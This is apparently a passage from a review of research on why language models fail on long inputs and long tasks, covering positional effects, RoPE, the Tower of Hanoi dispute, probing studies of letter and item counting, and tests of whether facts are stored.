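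In five small models, the logarithm of 1/a* accounted for 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the probability of the right answer fell, while the logarithm of length accounted for 2% to 8%. These are correlations, because Liu measured attention but did not change it.

The experiments on competing text are less convincing. Liu replaced the neutral filler with other sentences about secret codes, and Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. But some of these sentences gave another code for the river. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 such sentences on average, and nothing in the question indicated which code was right, so a wrong answer tells us little about the model. In texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% when no sentence contradicted the evidence, so sentences about the codes of other things hardly interfered.

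### The position of the task

Similar text can do more harm when the model has to work out which problem to solve. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a GSM8K problem in the middle or at the end of a long input. The filler was other mathematics problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, or unrelated prose. They tested nine models on 50 problems in each condition.

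MiMo-v2-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, solved 96% of the problems when they came at the end of 64,000 tokens of worked solutions, but only 8% when they came in the middle. With unrelated prose as filler, it did two points better in the middle than at the end. The drop therefore depended on both the problem's position and the similar text around it. Length alone cannot explain the drop, because the input was equally long in both positions.

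MiMo seems to have answered the wrong problem rather than solved the right one badly. In 98% of its errors in the middle of the worked solutions, it gave the correct answer to one of the filler problems. Some matches will occur by chance because the answers are often small whole numbers. But across the first five models tested, 76% of errors in the middle matched a filler answer, compared with 22% of errors at the end.

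Zhang and colleagues also put a second copy of the problem at the end, leaving the first in the middle. At 8,000 tokens, this brought all nine models within four points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end. With unanswered problems as filler, MiMo's accuracy rose from 22% to 98%, whereas two copies in the middle raised it to only 70%. At 64,000 tokens, the copy at the end fully restored MiMo's accuracy but left Qwen2.5-7B ten points short and GLM-4.7-FlashX twelve.

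The duplicate shows that the models could still solve the problem in a long input, but it doesn't show why they failed when the problem was in the middle. A model can ignore the first copy and answer the second, so the test is nearly the same as putting the problem at the end. Prompts also usually end with the question the user wants answered, so a model given a long list of unanswered problems has some reason to pick the last one. The researchers acknowledge that competition between questions might explain part of what they call a positional effect.

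Newer models did better when the filler was worked solutions. At 64,000 tokens, moving the problem from the end of the input to the middle changed the accuracy of GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 by at most four points, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell from 100% to 68%. When the filler was unanswered problems, all four lost between 16 and 56 points across the three input lengths.

### How distance can change attention

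Distance may also affect attention through the way models mark positions. Many open models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which treats the numbers representing a token as pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on their content and on the distance m between them:

S(m) = Re Σ z_n · e^(i·m·ω_n)

Here z_n depends on the content of the n-th pair, ω_n is how fast that pair rotates, and Re means the real part of the sum. Over 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair in Llama 3 makes more than 5,000 full turns and the slowest makes about a hundredth of one.

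*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) shows that this leads to a trade-off. Fast pairs help a model tell neighboring positions apart, but over long distances their contributions vary almost like random noise. This variation can reverse the order of two scores, so that a token that should attend to a country attends more to "chair" than to "France" just because the distance has changed. Slow pairs keep the order stable but hardly distinguish one position from the next. Wu, Du and Peng prove that, under certain conditions, at least one of these problems must occur beyond some length for a given difference between two scores. The proof covers a single attention unit, but a model has many and can use them for different purposes.

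To compare how reversed scores and blurred positions affect different tasks, the researchers calculated both from the internal states of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in 49 task settings. Reasoning tasks were relatively more prone to reversed scores, while multi-key retrieval tasks, in which a model must find one labeled item among many similar ones, were relatively more prone to blurred positions. This is some evidence that retrieval and reasoning fail differently in long inputs. But the results only rank the tasks against one another, so they don't show how many of a task's errors either problem causes.

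Wu and colleagues also strengthened or weakened the fast pairs, or stopped them from rotating, without retraining the models. Accuracy rose in nearly two thirds of the settings, by up to 20 points in Qwen and 25 in Llama. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers tried several adjustments in each setting and reported the best score on the same examples they used to choose it. Even if none had a real effect, the best of several would often beat the original by luck.

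RoPE could help explain why models do worse when the evidence is moved away from the question. It cannot easily explain why Llama did worse when Du and colleagues put spaces before both parts, because a RoPE score depends on position only through distance, and the distance between the evidence and the question did not change. The spaces themselves are a more likely cause, given how much harm they did in Liu's test, although the greater distance from the start of the prompt could also have contributed.

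### Reciting the evidence first

To reduce errors on long inputs, Du and colleagues propose that the model first copy out the relevant evidence. It then gets a new, short prompt containing only that evidence and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays added to the input, this method raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%.

The remedy also works as an intervention test. The second prompt contains only what the model itself found, so if the model now answers correctly, it could find the evidence but the long prompt kept it from using that evidence well. The test is imperfect because the method also raised Mistral's accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there was no filler, so some of the gain must come from something other than a shorter input, perhaps from repeating the problem.

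GPT-4o had less to gain from the method. Its largest improvement on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a test of long inputs, was four points, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens. The method also depends on the model copying the relevant passages accurately in the first step. If it leaves one out, it can't recover it in the second. Du and colleagues left open models out of the RULER test because those models' failures to find the evidence made the method score lower than answering directly.

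A long input can also reduce how much a model reasons. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a few hundred extra tokens could shorten the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 18% on average, and that longer prompts cut it by half. In a closer look at 30 mathematics problems, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones. A tester could easily mistake an error caused by shorter reasoning for a failure to use the evidence. The fixes would differ, since a model that stops too early might only need to reason for longer.

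### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A more public argument about long answers began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution has 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

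The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. All of them did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger ones, starting at seven or eight disks on the Tower of Hanoi. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that such models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

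Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment drafted largely by Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the design of the experiments. One objection was that the answers were too long for the 64,000 tokens Apple allowed. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks take 4,095 moves and some 41,000 tokens, while 13 disks take 8,191 moves and some 82,000 tokens. This objection holds for the largest puzzles, and Apple's revised paper leaves out those with more than 12 disks. It doesn't explain failures at eight disks, which take 255 moves and about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes in a revised version that most models failed well before they could have reached the token limit.

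The comment also argues that models stopped early without being forced to. In one replication, a model gave the pattern and broke off "to avoid making this too long". A grader who counts that as a failed solution cannot tell whether the model could have finished. But Apple's reply, in an appendix to the revised paper, reports that the first wrong move usually came early, which stopping to save space would not explain by itself. With eight disks, the first wrong move came around move 40, and with ten disks, which take 1,023 moves, it came within about the first hundred.

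Apple also checked whether choosing tokens at random caused the failures, since a small chance of error at each token adds up over a long answer. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles with random sampling and none without it.

Another of Apple's results is evidence against a fixed chance of error at each move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins by moving the top ten to the target peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the solution for ten. Claude therefore failed in a part of the solution that it had completed with ten disks. It may have tried a different method for the larger puzzle or reasoned less carefully about it.

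### Puzzles without a solution

Lawsen correctly objected that some cases of another puzzle, River Crossing, have no solution. In this puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Apple had tested six or more actor-agent pairs with a boat that holds three people, which makes the puzzle impossible, and had counted every attempt as a failure. The revised paper drops these cases. Apple replied that most models already failed with three pairs, a case that can be solved in only 11 moves.

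*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions. The model had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple used for three pairs. With a boat for four, it reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves lead to a solution. The failures Apple reported with three pairs therefore reflect the models it tested, not a general inability of reasoning models to solve the puzzle.

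A smaller objection concerns Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. Apple told the models to use the fewest moves possible, but the grader accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution can be much harder than finding a valid one, so the models may have worked to meet a requirement that didn't affect their score.

### Shorter answers, same failure

If long answers are the main problem on the Tower of Hanoi, dividing the solution into short pieces should help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials for each number of disks from three to ten. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, often making legal moves back and forth without getting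 closer to the goal.

This is evidence against output length as the main cause, but it does not show that single steps got harder. A complete solution still required every part to be right, so larger puzzles would fail more often even if the error rate per part stayed constant, as with the carries in long sums.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let the model make one move at a time in a simulated puzzle. The program blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one, so the model didn't have to keep track of the puzzle's disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often returned to earlier positions and repeated the moves they had made there.

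The models evidently had difficulty with more than tracking the disks. The interactive version may have been harder because a model that makes a single move has to work out where it is in the procedure, whereas one that writes the whole solution can follow a memorized sequence from the start. Su and colleagues used only this puzzle and ran each test once, so the exact sizes at which the models failed are uncertain.

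### Knowing the procedure and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one in fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable percentages. The program is a standard textbook example that the models may have memorized, but the result still rules out the explanation that they did not know how to solve the puzzle.

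Apple objected that tools would hide what it wanted to measure, which was whether models can carry out a long series of logical steps themselves. It had also put the full procedure into the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. The models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as without it. This surprised Apple, because following a procedure should be easier than finding one. But it is what one would expect if the models already knew the procedure and had trouble carrying it out, as the other side's evidence also suggests.

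In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) randomly labeled the ten disks in a Tower of Hanoi puzzle to make memorized solutions less useful. They also gave the models a rule for choosing which disk to move, based on the move's number in binary. For move 12, written 1100, the last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still became much less accurate as the number of requested moves rose.

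The researchers explain this by small errors in attention that build up until they push the model to a wrong token. If c is the length of the task, they predict an accuracy of

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

where r measures the noise, q is roughly the number of different ways to go wrong, Γ is the gamma function, and γ is its incomplete version. When q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). With r at 0.0001, the model completes 98% of tasks with 50 steps, 63% with 100 and 22% with 200. If errors were independent and the model also completed 63% of tasks with 100 steps, it would complete about 80% with 50 and 40% with 200. Errors that build up together can therefore produce a long stretch of good results followed by a steep fall, which looks like a sudden collapse of reasoning.

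The formula matched most of the results on eight tasks. This is only moderate evidence for noise in attention, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many gradual declines, and a version that assumed uncorrelated errors fitted about as well. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until Raju and Netrapalli told the model which method to use. Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which they had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite a multiplication as a product of polynomials, which labeled each digit with its place. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

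### When errors lead to more errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a simpler task to separate planning from execution. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt contained all the necessary facts, and the model had nothing to plan. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

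The chance of an error also rose from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation. Even when all of these were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the longer input did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, so models without reasoning became less reliable after seeing their own mistakes.

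Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and they could also complete many more steps within a single answer. Measured by the length at which a model still finished half of its runs without a mistake, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps without reasoning, while the reasoning model R1 managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Models released within a year of each other differed so much that it is hard to attribute failures after a few hundred steps to a limit that all models of this type share.

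A long addition task is easier than the Tower of Hanoi, where the model must choose the right move as well as update the position correctly. *LEAD* (2026) describes a way to tell these two difficulties apart in puzzles. The prompt supplies the best strategy, and the model writes out each move and the resulting position. A grader can then see whether the model chose the wrong move or chose the right one but updated the position incorrectly.

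### Tests on newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests stronger models than earlier puzzle studies did, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, one of which is the Tower of Hanoi. It attributes the sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi to errors that compound until a model can no longer keep track of the position. GPT-5 Pro's context window holds 400,000 tokens, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's holds about a million. Lawsen estimates that a ten-disk solution takes only about 10,000 tokens, so the size of the window would not explain a failure at that length.

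Having many steps doesn't always cause errors, however. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested 16 open models on chains of simple deductions, in which one random symbol implies the next. Most models scored at or near 100% on chains of up to 64 steps. At 128 steps, all five models tuned to follow instructions but not specially trained to reason still scored 100%. Some reasoning models did worse, including two versions of DeepSeek-R1: the one with 14 billion parameters fell to 85%, and the one with 8 billion fell to 70%.

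The Tower of Hanoi becomes difficult at a similar length, since seven disks take 127 moves. But in a deduction chain, as in the chains of links that Dai and Fan tested, the model can look up each step in the prompt, whereas in the Tower of Hanoi the same few disks and pegs recur and the right move depends on a position that changes with each move.

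## Measurements inside the model: is the right answer there but unused?

Changing the input or the answer can narrow down the cause of an error, but it doesn't show what happened inside the network. A model that says "strawberry" has two r's may never have computed the correct count, or it may have computed three and then output another number. With open models, researchers can record the internal state, meaning the numbers that represent each token after each layer, and look for the count there. They can look for facts in the same way, since a model may store an answer that it doesn't give.

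### Three tools

The simplest kind of probe is linear and computes

z = W·h

where h is the state at one token after one layer, and W is a table of weights with one row for each possible count. The row with the highest result is the probe's reading. Researchers adjust W on words whose letters they have counted, then test it on other words. The language model itself doesn't change.

The logit lens needs no training, because it uses the model's own last step. After the final layer, a model multiplies its state by a fixed table to give every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then turns these scores into probabilities. The lens applies this step to a middle layer to get a provisional answer. If the lens gives "3" at layer 20 and "1" at the end, the layers in between have changed the answer. But middle layers may store numbers in a form that the last step can't decode. Hasani,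 Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, found the lens too noisy to be reliable for numbers.

Activation patching is an intervention test on the network's insides. Researchers run a "clean" prompt, such as "The number of a's in apple is", and save its internal states. They then run a "corrupted" prompt with another answer, such as the same question about "ada", and copy in one saved state. If the answer moves toward the clean one, that part of the network carries relevant information. Datta and colleagues measure the shift with

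R = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

where Δ is the logit of the clean prompt's right answer minus the average logit of the two strongest wrong answers. Suppose Δ is 2 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. If patching raises it to 0.5, R is 1.5/3, so that one state restores half of the difference. If patching lowers it to −1.3, R is −0.1, and the state works against the right answer.

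### Letter counts in twelve small models

Datta and colleagues used all three tools on models from the Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Half were base models and half were tuned to follow instructions. The test had 10,000 questions, with the counts 1, 2 and 3 equally common, and each model had to answer in a single pass. The base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, because Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1" and Llama spread its answers about evenly over the three counts.

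The probes did much better. Datta and colleagues trained a separate one for each letter and layer, and compared three places in Qwen2.5-3B:

| Where the probe read the state | What it had to read | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A single token | The letter's count in that token | Above 90% in the early layers |
| The last token of the word | The letter's count in the word | Above 80% |
| The last token of the prompt, where the model gives its answer | The letter's count in the word | Below 80% |

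They report that the right count was readable whether or not the model answered correctly. Logit lens results then suggested that the errors arose at the end of the network. On about 100 questions that Qwen2.5-3B got wrong, the attention step of the last layer lowered the probability of the right answer by about 9 percentage points, and the small network that follows it lowered it by another 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the loss, about 7.5 points, came from the last small network.

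Patching was less conclusive. Information moved from the word and the letter to later tokens through the middle layers, but no attention unit specialized in carrying it. Most effects were below 5%, and even units that restored 30% or more showed no recognizable attention pattern. The lack of a specialized unit is more convincing because the researchers gave strong effects more weight when averaging. Scores of 0.4, 0, 0 and 0 would average 0.4 under their method instead of 0.1, so a dedicated pathway should have stood out.

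The larger models and those tuned to follow instructions showed the same patterns. Datta and colleagues conclude that "the failure is not one of representation, but of utilization", which is a use failure in this report's terms.

Some of the supporting results are weaker than they look. The instruction-tuned models mostly alternated between "1" and "2" and scored around 40%, which the researchers treat as close to random. They attribute Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's slightly better score to its tendency to answer "1". But when the three counts are equally common, answers unrelated to the true count score one third on average, even if the answer is always "1". A score of 40% on 10,000 questions therefore means that a little information about the count did reach the answer.

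The researchers also found that models did worse when the letter came at both the start and the end of the word. Those words contain the letter at least twice, so a model that always answers "1" gets them all wrong. The researchers reported lower accuracy on vowels and on words with more tokens, but the counts are probably higher in those cases too, so none of these results is good evidence about which words are hard to count.

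### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe with enough weights might memorize the right output for every word instead of reading it from the model. To detect this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed giving the probe a second task, called a control task, with arbitrary answers. The real task was to label each word's part of speech from the internal states of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels. The model can't contain these labels, so a probe that gets them right has memorized them.

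A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A larger probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call this difference selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe's high score on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo's representations.

Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks. They argue that they didn't need to, because no word from a probe's training appeared in its test. This addresses much of the concern about memorization. A probe can learn a word's random label only if that word appears in training, so its control score on new words would fall to chance. Their probes were also linear, and linear probes memorize less.

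The probes could still have memorized parts of words. In the tests at the end of the word and the end of the prompt, the words were new, but their tokens could have appeared in the training words. Since a word's letter count is the sum of the counts in its tokens, a linear probe could learn from other words that "berry" adds two r's and apply that to "strawberry". The single-token test is less vulnerable to this because its tokens were also new, but tokenizers often have separate tokens for "berry", "Berry" and "berry" with a space before it, so a probe may have trained on near-copies of its test items.

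The probes' 80% and the models' 33% also come from different tests. The probes' test included words without the letter, while the models were asked only about words that contained it. Few words contain a letter such as q twice, so a probe for q may only have had to tell whether the letter was present, and guessing would then be right half the time. However, the probes' accuracy was high for most letters, so a few easy ones can't explain the whole gap.

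### A spelling or a count

Even a perfect probe would not show what the model has worked out. Datta and colleagues write that models often compute the correct answer internally, but they trained each probe for one letter. The letter was therefore built into the probe, whereas the model has to get it from the question. If the model's internal state for "strawberry" simply records the spelling, a probe for r can output 3 even though the model hasn't counted the r's.

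A tester could check this by asking the model about the b's in "strawberry" while probing for the number of r's. If the results were as good as when the question was about r's, the probe would be reading the spelling. The model would still be failing to use information it has, but the failure would be in counting the letters, not in reporting a count it had already made.

The lower accuracy at the end of the prompt also complicates the diagnosis, because some of the information seems to get lost, or become harder to read, before it reaches the place where the model answers. But a difference in probe accuracy between two places can reflect the probe as well as the model. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Part of the first layer's advantage in accuracy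 may have come from words being easier to identify there.

### Suppressing the right answer or adding a default

The logit-lens result has a simpler explanation than suppression. Datta and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong, and tracked the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the right answer. This gap must be positive at the final layer because the model gives the token with the highest probability, so only the layer where the gap opens is informative.

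Suppose the last layers of Qwen2.5-3B push the answer to every letter-counting question toward "1". This would lower the probability of the right answer when the true count is 2 or 3, which would look like suppression, but raise it when the true count is 1. Running the lens on correctly answered questions would show whether the layers lower the probability of right answers in general or just raise the probability of "1".

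The researchers cite one patching result as support for suppression. Copying in the clean state of one attention unit in Qwen2.5-3B made the answer worse by 10% to 15%. They place this unit in the final layer but label it layer 32, and the model has 36 layers, so it may not belong to the part the lens picked out. The two methods also cover different cases, because the patching experiments used only prompts where the model already favored the right answer, while the lens analysis covered only wrong answers.

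### Counts that a model does use

Hasani and colleagues tested more directly whether a model can use the information in its internal states. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a short prompt with one placeholder item and asked how many items there were. Then they replaced the placeholder's internal state with that of an item from another list, such as the fifth "apple" in a row. If the model answers "5", the copied state contained a count of five in a form the model can use. For rows of up to nine identical items, the model gave the number matching the item's position a probability of 0.84 to 1.00. For lists of different items, that probability fell to 0.26 at the sixth item and 0.05 at the eighth.

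They also moved a running count from one list to another. Suppose one list has six items and another has four, and the states of the last two items in the first list replace those of the first two in the second. A model that continues from the copied count should answer 6 + 4 − 2 = 8. On a scale where 1 means the answer shifts completely to this prediction, the score was 0.90 when the question came before the list, but only 0.16 when it came after. When the question comes after, the model has no instruction to count while it reads the list, so it may keep a weaker tally or store it elsewhere.

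The commas between items also encoded the count, often more clearly than the items did. When Hasani and colleagues replaced the state of every comma with that of the first, the model could hardly count. This may partly explain why separators helped in the experiments of Zhang, Cao and You, although those used letters and longer strings.

These results show that a count inside a model can determine its answer, which a probe can't show. But the lists were short enough for the model to count well, so the results explain how it succeeds more than why it fails. Hasani and colleagues also found that larger counts became readable only in deeper layers, from about layer 5 for small numbers to layer 16 for nine. They suggest that a network's depth limits how far it can count.

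### Removing the part that writes the wrong number

If a late layer overwrites a correct count, disabling that layer should restore the count. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) tried this with lists such as "apple" written ten times. Each word was one token, so tokenization did not obscure the number of words. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, while the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models answered correctly. Unlike in the letter-counting study, larger models in the Qwen family did better.

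For every tested list length from 8 to 15 words, the logit lens in Llama-3.2-1B read 12 before the small network in layer 14 and 8 after it. The lens shows one wrong number replacing another, although Venkatesh describes this as overwriting a correctly encoded count. With that small network switched off, the model gave the wrong answers 7, 8, 8, 8, 16 and 16 for lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 words.

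The result for Llama-3.2-3B was better. Venkatesh replaced the output of a small network in a late layer with its average output on lists of different words. For the same six lengths, the model now answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14. Three answers were right and the others were off by one. The unaltered model had answered 14 for ten, eleven and twelve words. An approximate count must therefore have reached the late layers, where this small network kept it from determining the answer. The model also counted ten words correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them, or when the question started with "How many".

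Probes tracked the exact count almost perfectly in the failing models, which is evidence that the count was present. But Venkatesh trained each probe on only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 repeated words, and every extra word made the prompt one token longer. A probe that tracked the prompt's length would have done just as well. Adding unrelated text of varying length would separate word count from prompt length.

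In another of Venkatesh's tests, Qwen2.5-3B still answered 10 when "banana" replaced the fifth of ten apples. Several layers gave the banana two to four times as much attention as an apple, so Venkatesh concludes that the model notices the banana but fails to correct the count. The result also gives some reason to suspect that the model is just reporting the length of the list. But the kind of item does affect its answer, because it answered 0 when all the items were bananas.

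### Readable where the model answers

Probes are most informative when they read the same numbers that the model turns into its answer. *RepProbe* (2026) does this for a model that counts repeated actions in videos, using a linear probe to read the count from the final layer at the last token of the prompt. The model's output step is also linear, apart from a normalization, so the probe has no more capacity than that step. *RepProbe* infers that the count is available in the form the output step needs.

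This rules out the objection that the probe did the counting itself, but the output step may still be unable to read the count. If a state consisted of two numbers, with the first equal to the count and the output step using only the second, a probe trained on such states would be right every time, even though the count had no effect on the answer. Something similar seems to happen in real models, since Dai and Fan found that editing the readable count at the final token almost never changed the answer. Garcia (2026), cited by Ait Hou and colleagues, also reports that the directions in which models store a count are poorly aligned with those that produce digits.

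Ait Hou and colleagues report the most carefully controlled probe results. They had seven models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, count the items in lists of 3 to 15 common words. When a model miscounted, a probe at the point of answering still read the true count 85% to 96% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 7%, and always choosing the most frequent true count would have scored 11% to 26%. A probe trained to read the model's own wrong answer identified it only 40% to 76% of the time.

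The errors suggest that the failure occurs late in the model's computation. Qwen2.5-32B counted every list of ten common words correctly but only 5% of lists of eleven, and it tended to answer odd lengths with a nearby even number. If the model had lost track of the items, its accuracy would be unlikely to recover at every even length. However, a probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 items gave about 10 for every longer list, so it had not found a general counter.

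As in Venkatesh's experiments, intervening in a late layer helped only some models. Ait Hou and colleagues multiplied the output of a small network in a late layer by −0.5, which reverses its sign and halves its size. This corrected 20% of the errors on odd-length lists in Qwen2.5-32B and 25% in the 14-billion-parameter version, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of error. In the larger Qwen model, it corrected 84 wrong answers overall but made 182 correct answers wrong.

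Asking the models to list the items before answering worked far better, with Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B getting 97% to 100% of the counts right. But a model can count the items afresh once it has written them out, so this result doesn't show that it used the count it had represented internally during its first attempt.

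## Tests of whether the fact is stored

A single right answer that the model is unlikely to have guessed is good evidence that it has stored the fact. Showing that a fact is missing is harder, because a model that answers wrongly may have stored the fact but failed to recall it. The tester has to try the settings most likely to elicit the fact and see the model fail in all of them. Even then, the model might have succeeded in another setting, so the diagnosis depends on which settings were tested. Researchers have tried giving models more attempts, more context, the beginning of the answer, and the missing fact itself.

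### More attempts

The easiest test is to ask the model the same question several times. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions. Each model answered every question six times, once by always taking the most probable token and five times with some randomness. The researchers classed a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were. They set aside the rest, so the method doesn't cover facts that a model gets right only some of the time.

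They then changed the prompt for the known facts. The mildest version asked for factual and precise answers, and the harshest began with three wrong answers to other questions. Depending on the model and the prompt, 4% to 24% of the answers were now wrong. Gemma 2 correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron under the original prompt, but answered "pentagon" when told to be factual. Missing knowledge can't explain such an error, since the model had just answered correctly six times out of six.

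Adding an instruction to be accurate despite any problems in the text corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known facts, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of those on unknown facts. Part of this difference comes from how the facts were classified. A fact counted as known only because another prompt had already elicited it, so almost any change of prompt might restore some of the lost answers. The low figures for unknown facts suggest that six failures under one prompt predict failure under a similar one, but they don't show that the facts were missing, because none of these prompts gave the model any context about them.

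### Ten questions about each fact

Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion in Israel supply that context. They collected 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers very probably include in their training text. Each fact has ten questions. Two test whether the model has encoded the fact, their word for stored. Four test whether the model knows it, and the other four are multiple-choice versions of those four.

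For example, an invented article might read, "The Port Ellery lighthouse stands on the northern edge of the harbor. It opened in 1911. Its designer was the engineer Marta Quell." The two encoding questions use the article. In one, the model receives the text up to the word "engineer" and continues it. In the other, the question "Who designed the lighthouse?" replaces the last sentence. The four knowledge questions come without the article. Two direct ones ask who designed the Port Ellery lighthouse, once in the article's wording and once in everyday language. Two reversed ones ask which lighthouse Marta Quell designed.

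The model answers each question eight times, and a second model grades the answers. The question's grade is

g = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Partly correct and ungradable answers don't count. The model has encoded the fact if *at least one* of the two encoding questions has a grade above 0.5. It knows the fact if *every one* of the four knowledge questions does. The encoding test never allows reasoning, which might let the model work the answer out from other facts. The knowledge test runs once without reasoning and once with it.

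Suppose a model produces these results for the lighthouse:

| Question | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the article | 3 of 7 (0.43) | not used |
| Question after the article's text | 6 of 8 (0.75) | not used |
| Direct | 7 of 8 (0.88) | 8 of 8 (1.00) |
| Direct, everyday wording | 6 of 8 (0.75) | 8 of 8 (1.00) |
| Reversed | 2 of 8 (0.25) | 6 of 8 (0.75) |
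| Reversed, everyday wording | 1 of 7 (0.14) | 5 of 8 (0.63) |

The model has encoded the fact, because one encoding question has a grade of 0.75. Without reasoning it doesn't know the fact, because it fails both reversed questions. With reasoning it does. Calderon and colleagues, who refer to reasoning as thinking, sort every fact into one of five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with reasoning |
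|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Yes or no |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The lighthouse fact falls narrowly under recall with thinking. One more mistake on the last question would lower the grade to exactly 0.5 and make the fact a recall failure. Two more mistakes on the question that follows the article's text would make it a case of inference without encoding.

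An encoding failure is the closest the method comes to demonstrating a knowledge gap. "Recall failure" is narrower here than in ordinary use, because it excludes cases where a model needs reasoning to find a stored fact, which is also a failure to recall it directly.

### What the models had stored

Calderon and colleagues profiled 13 models. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for six of them.

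| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
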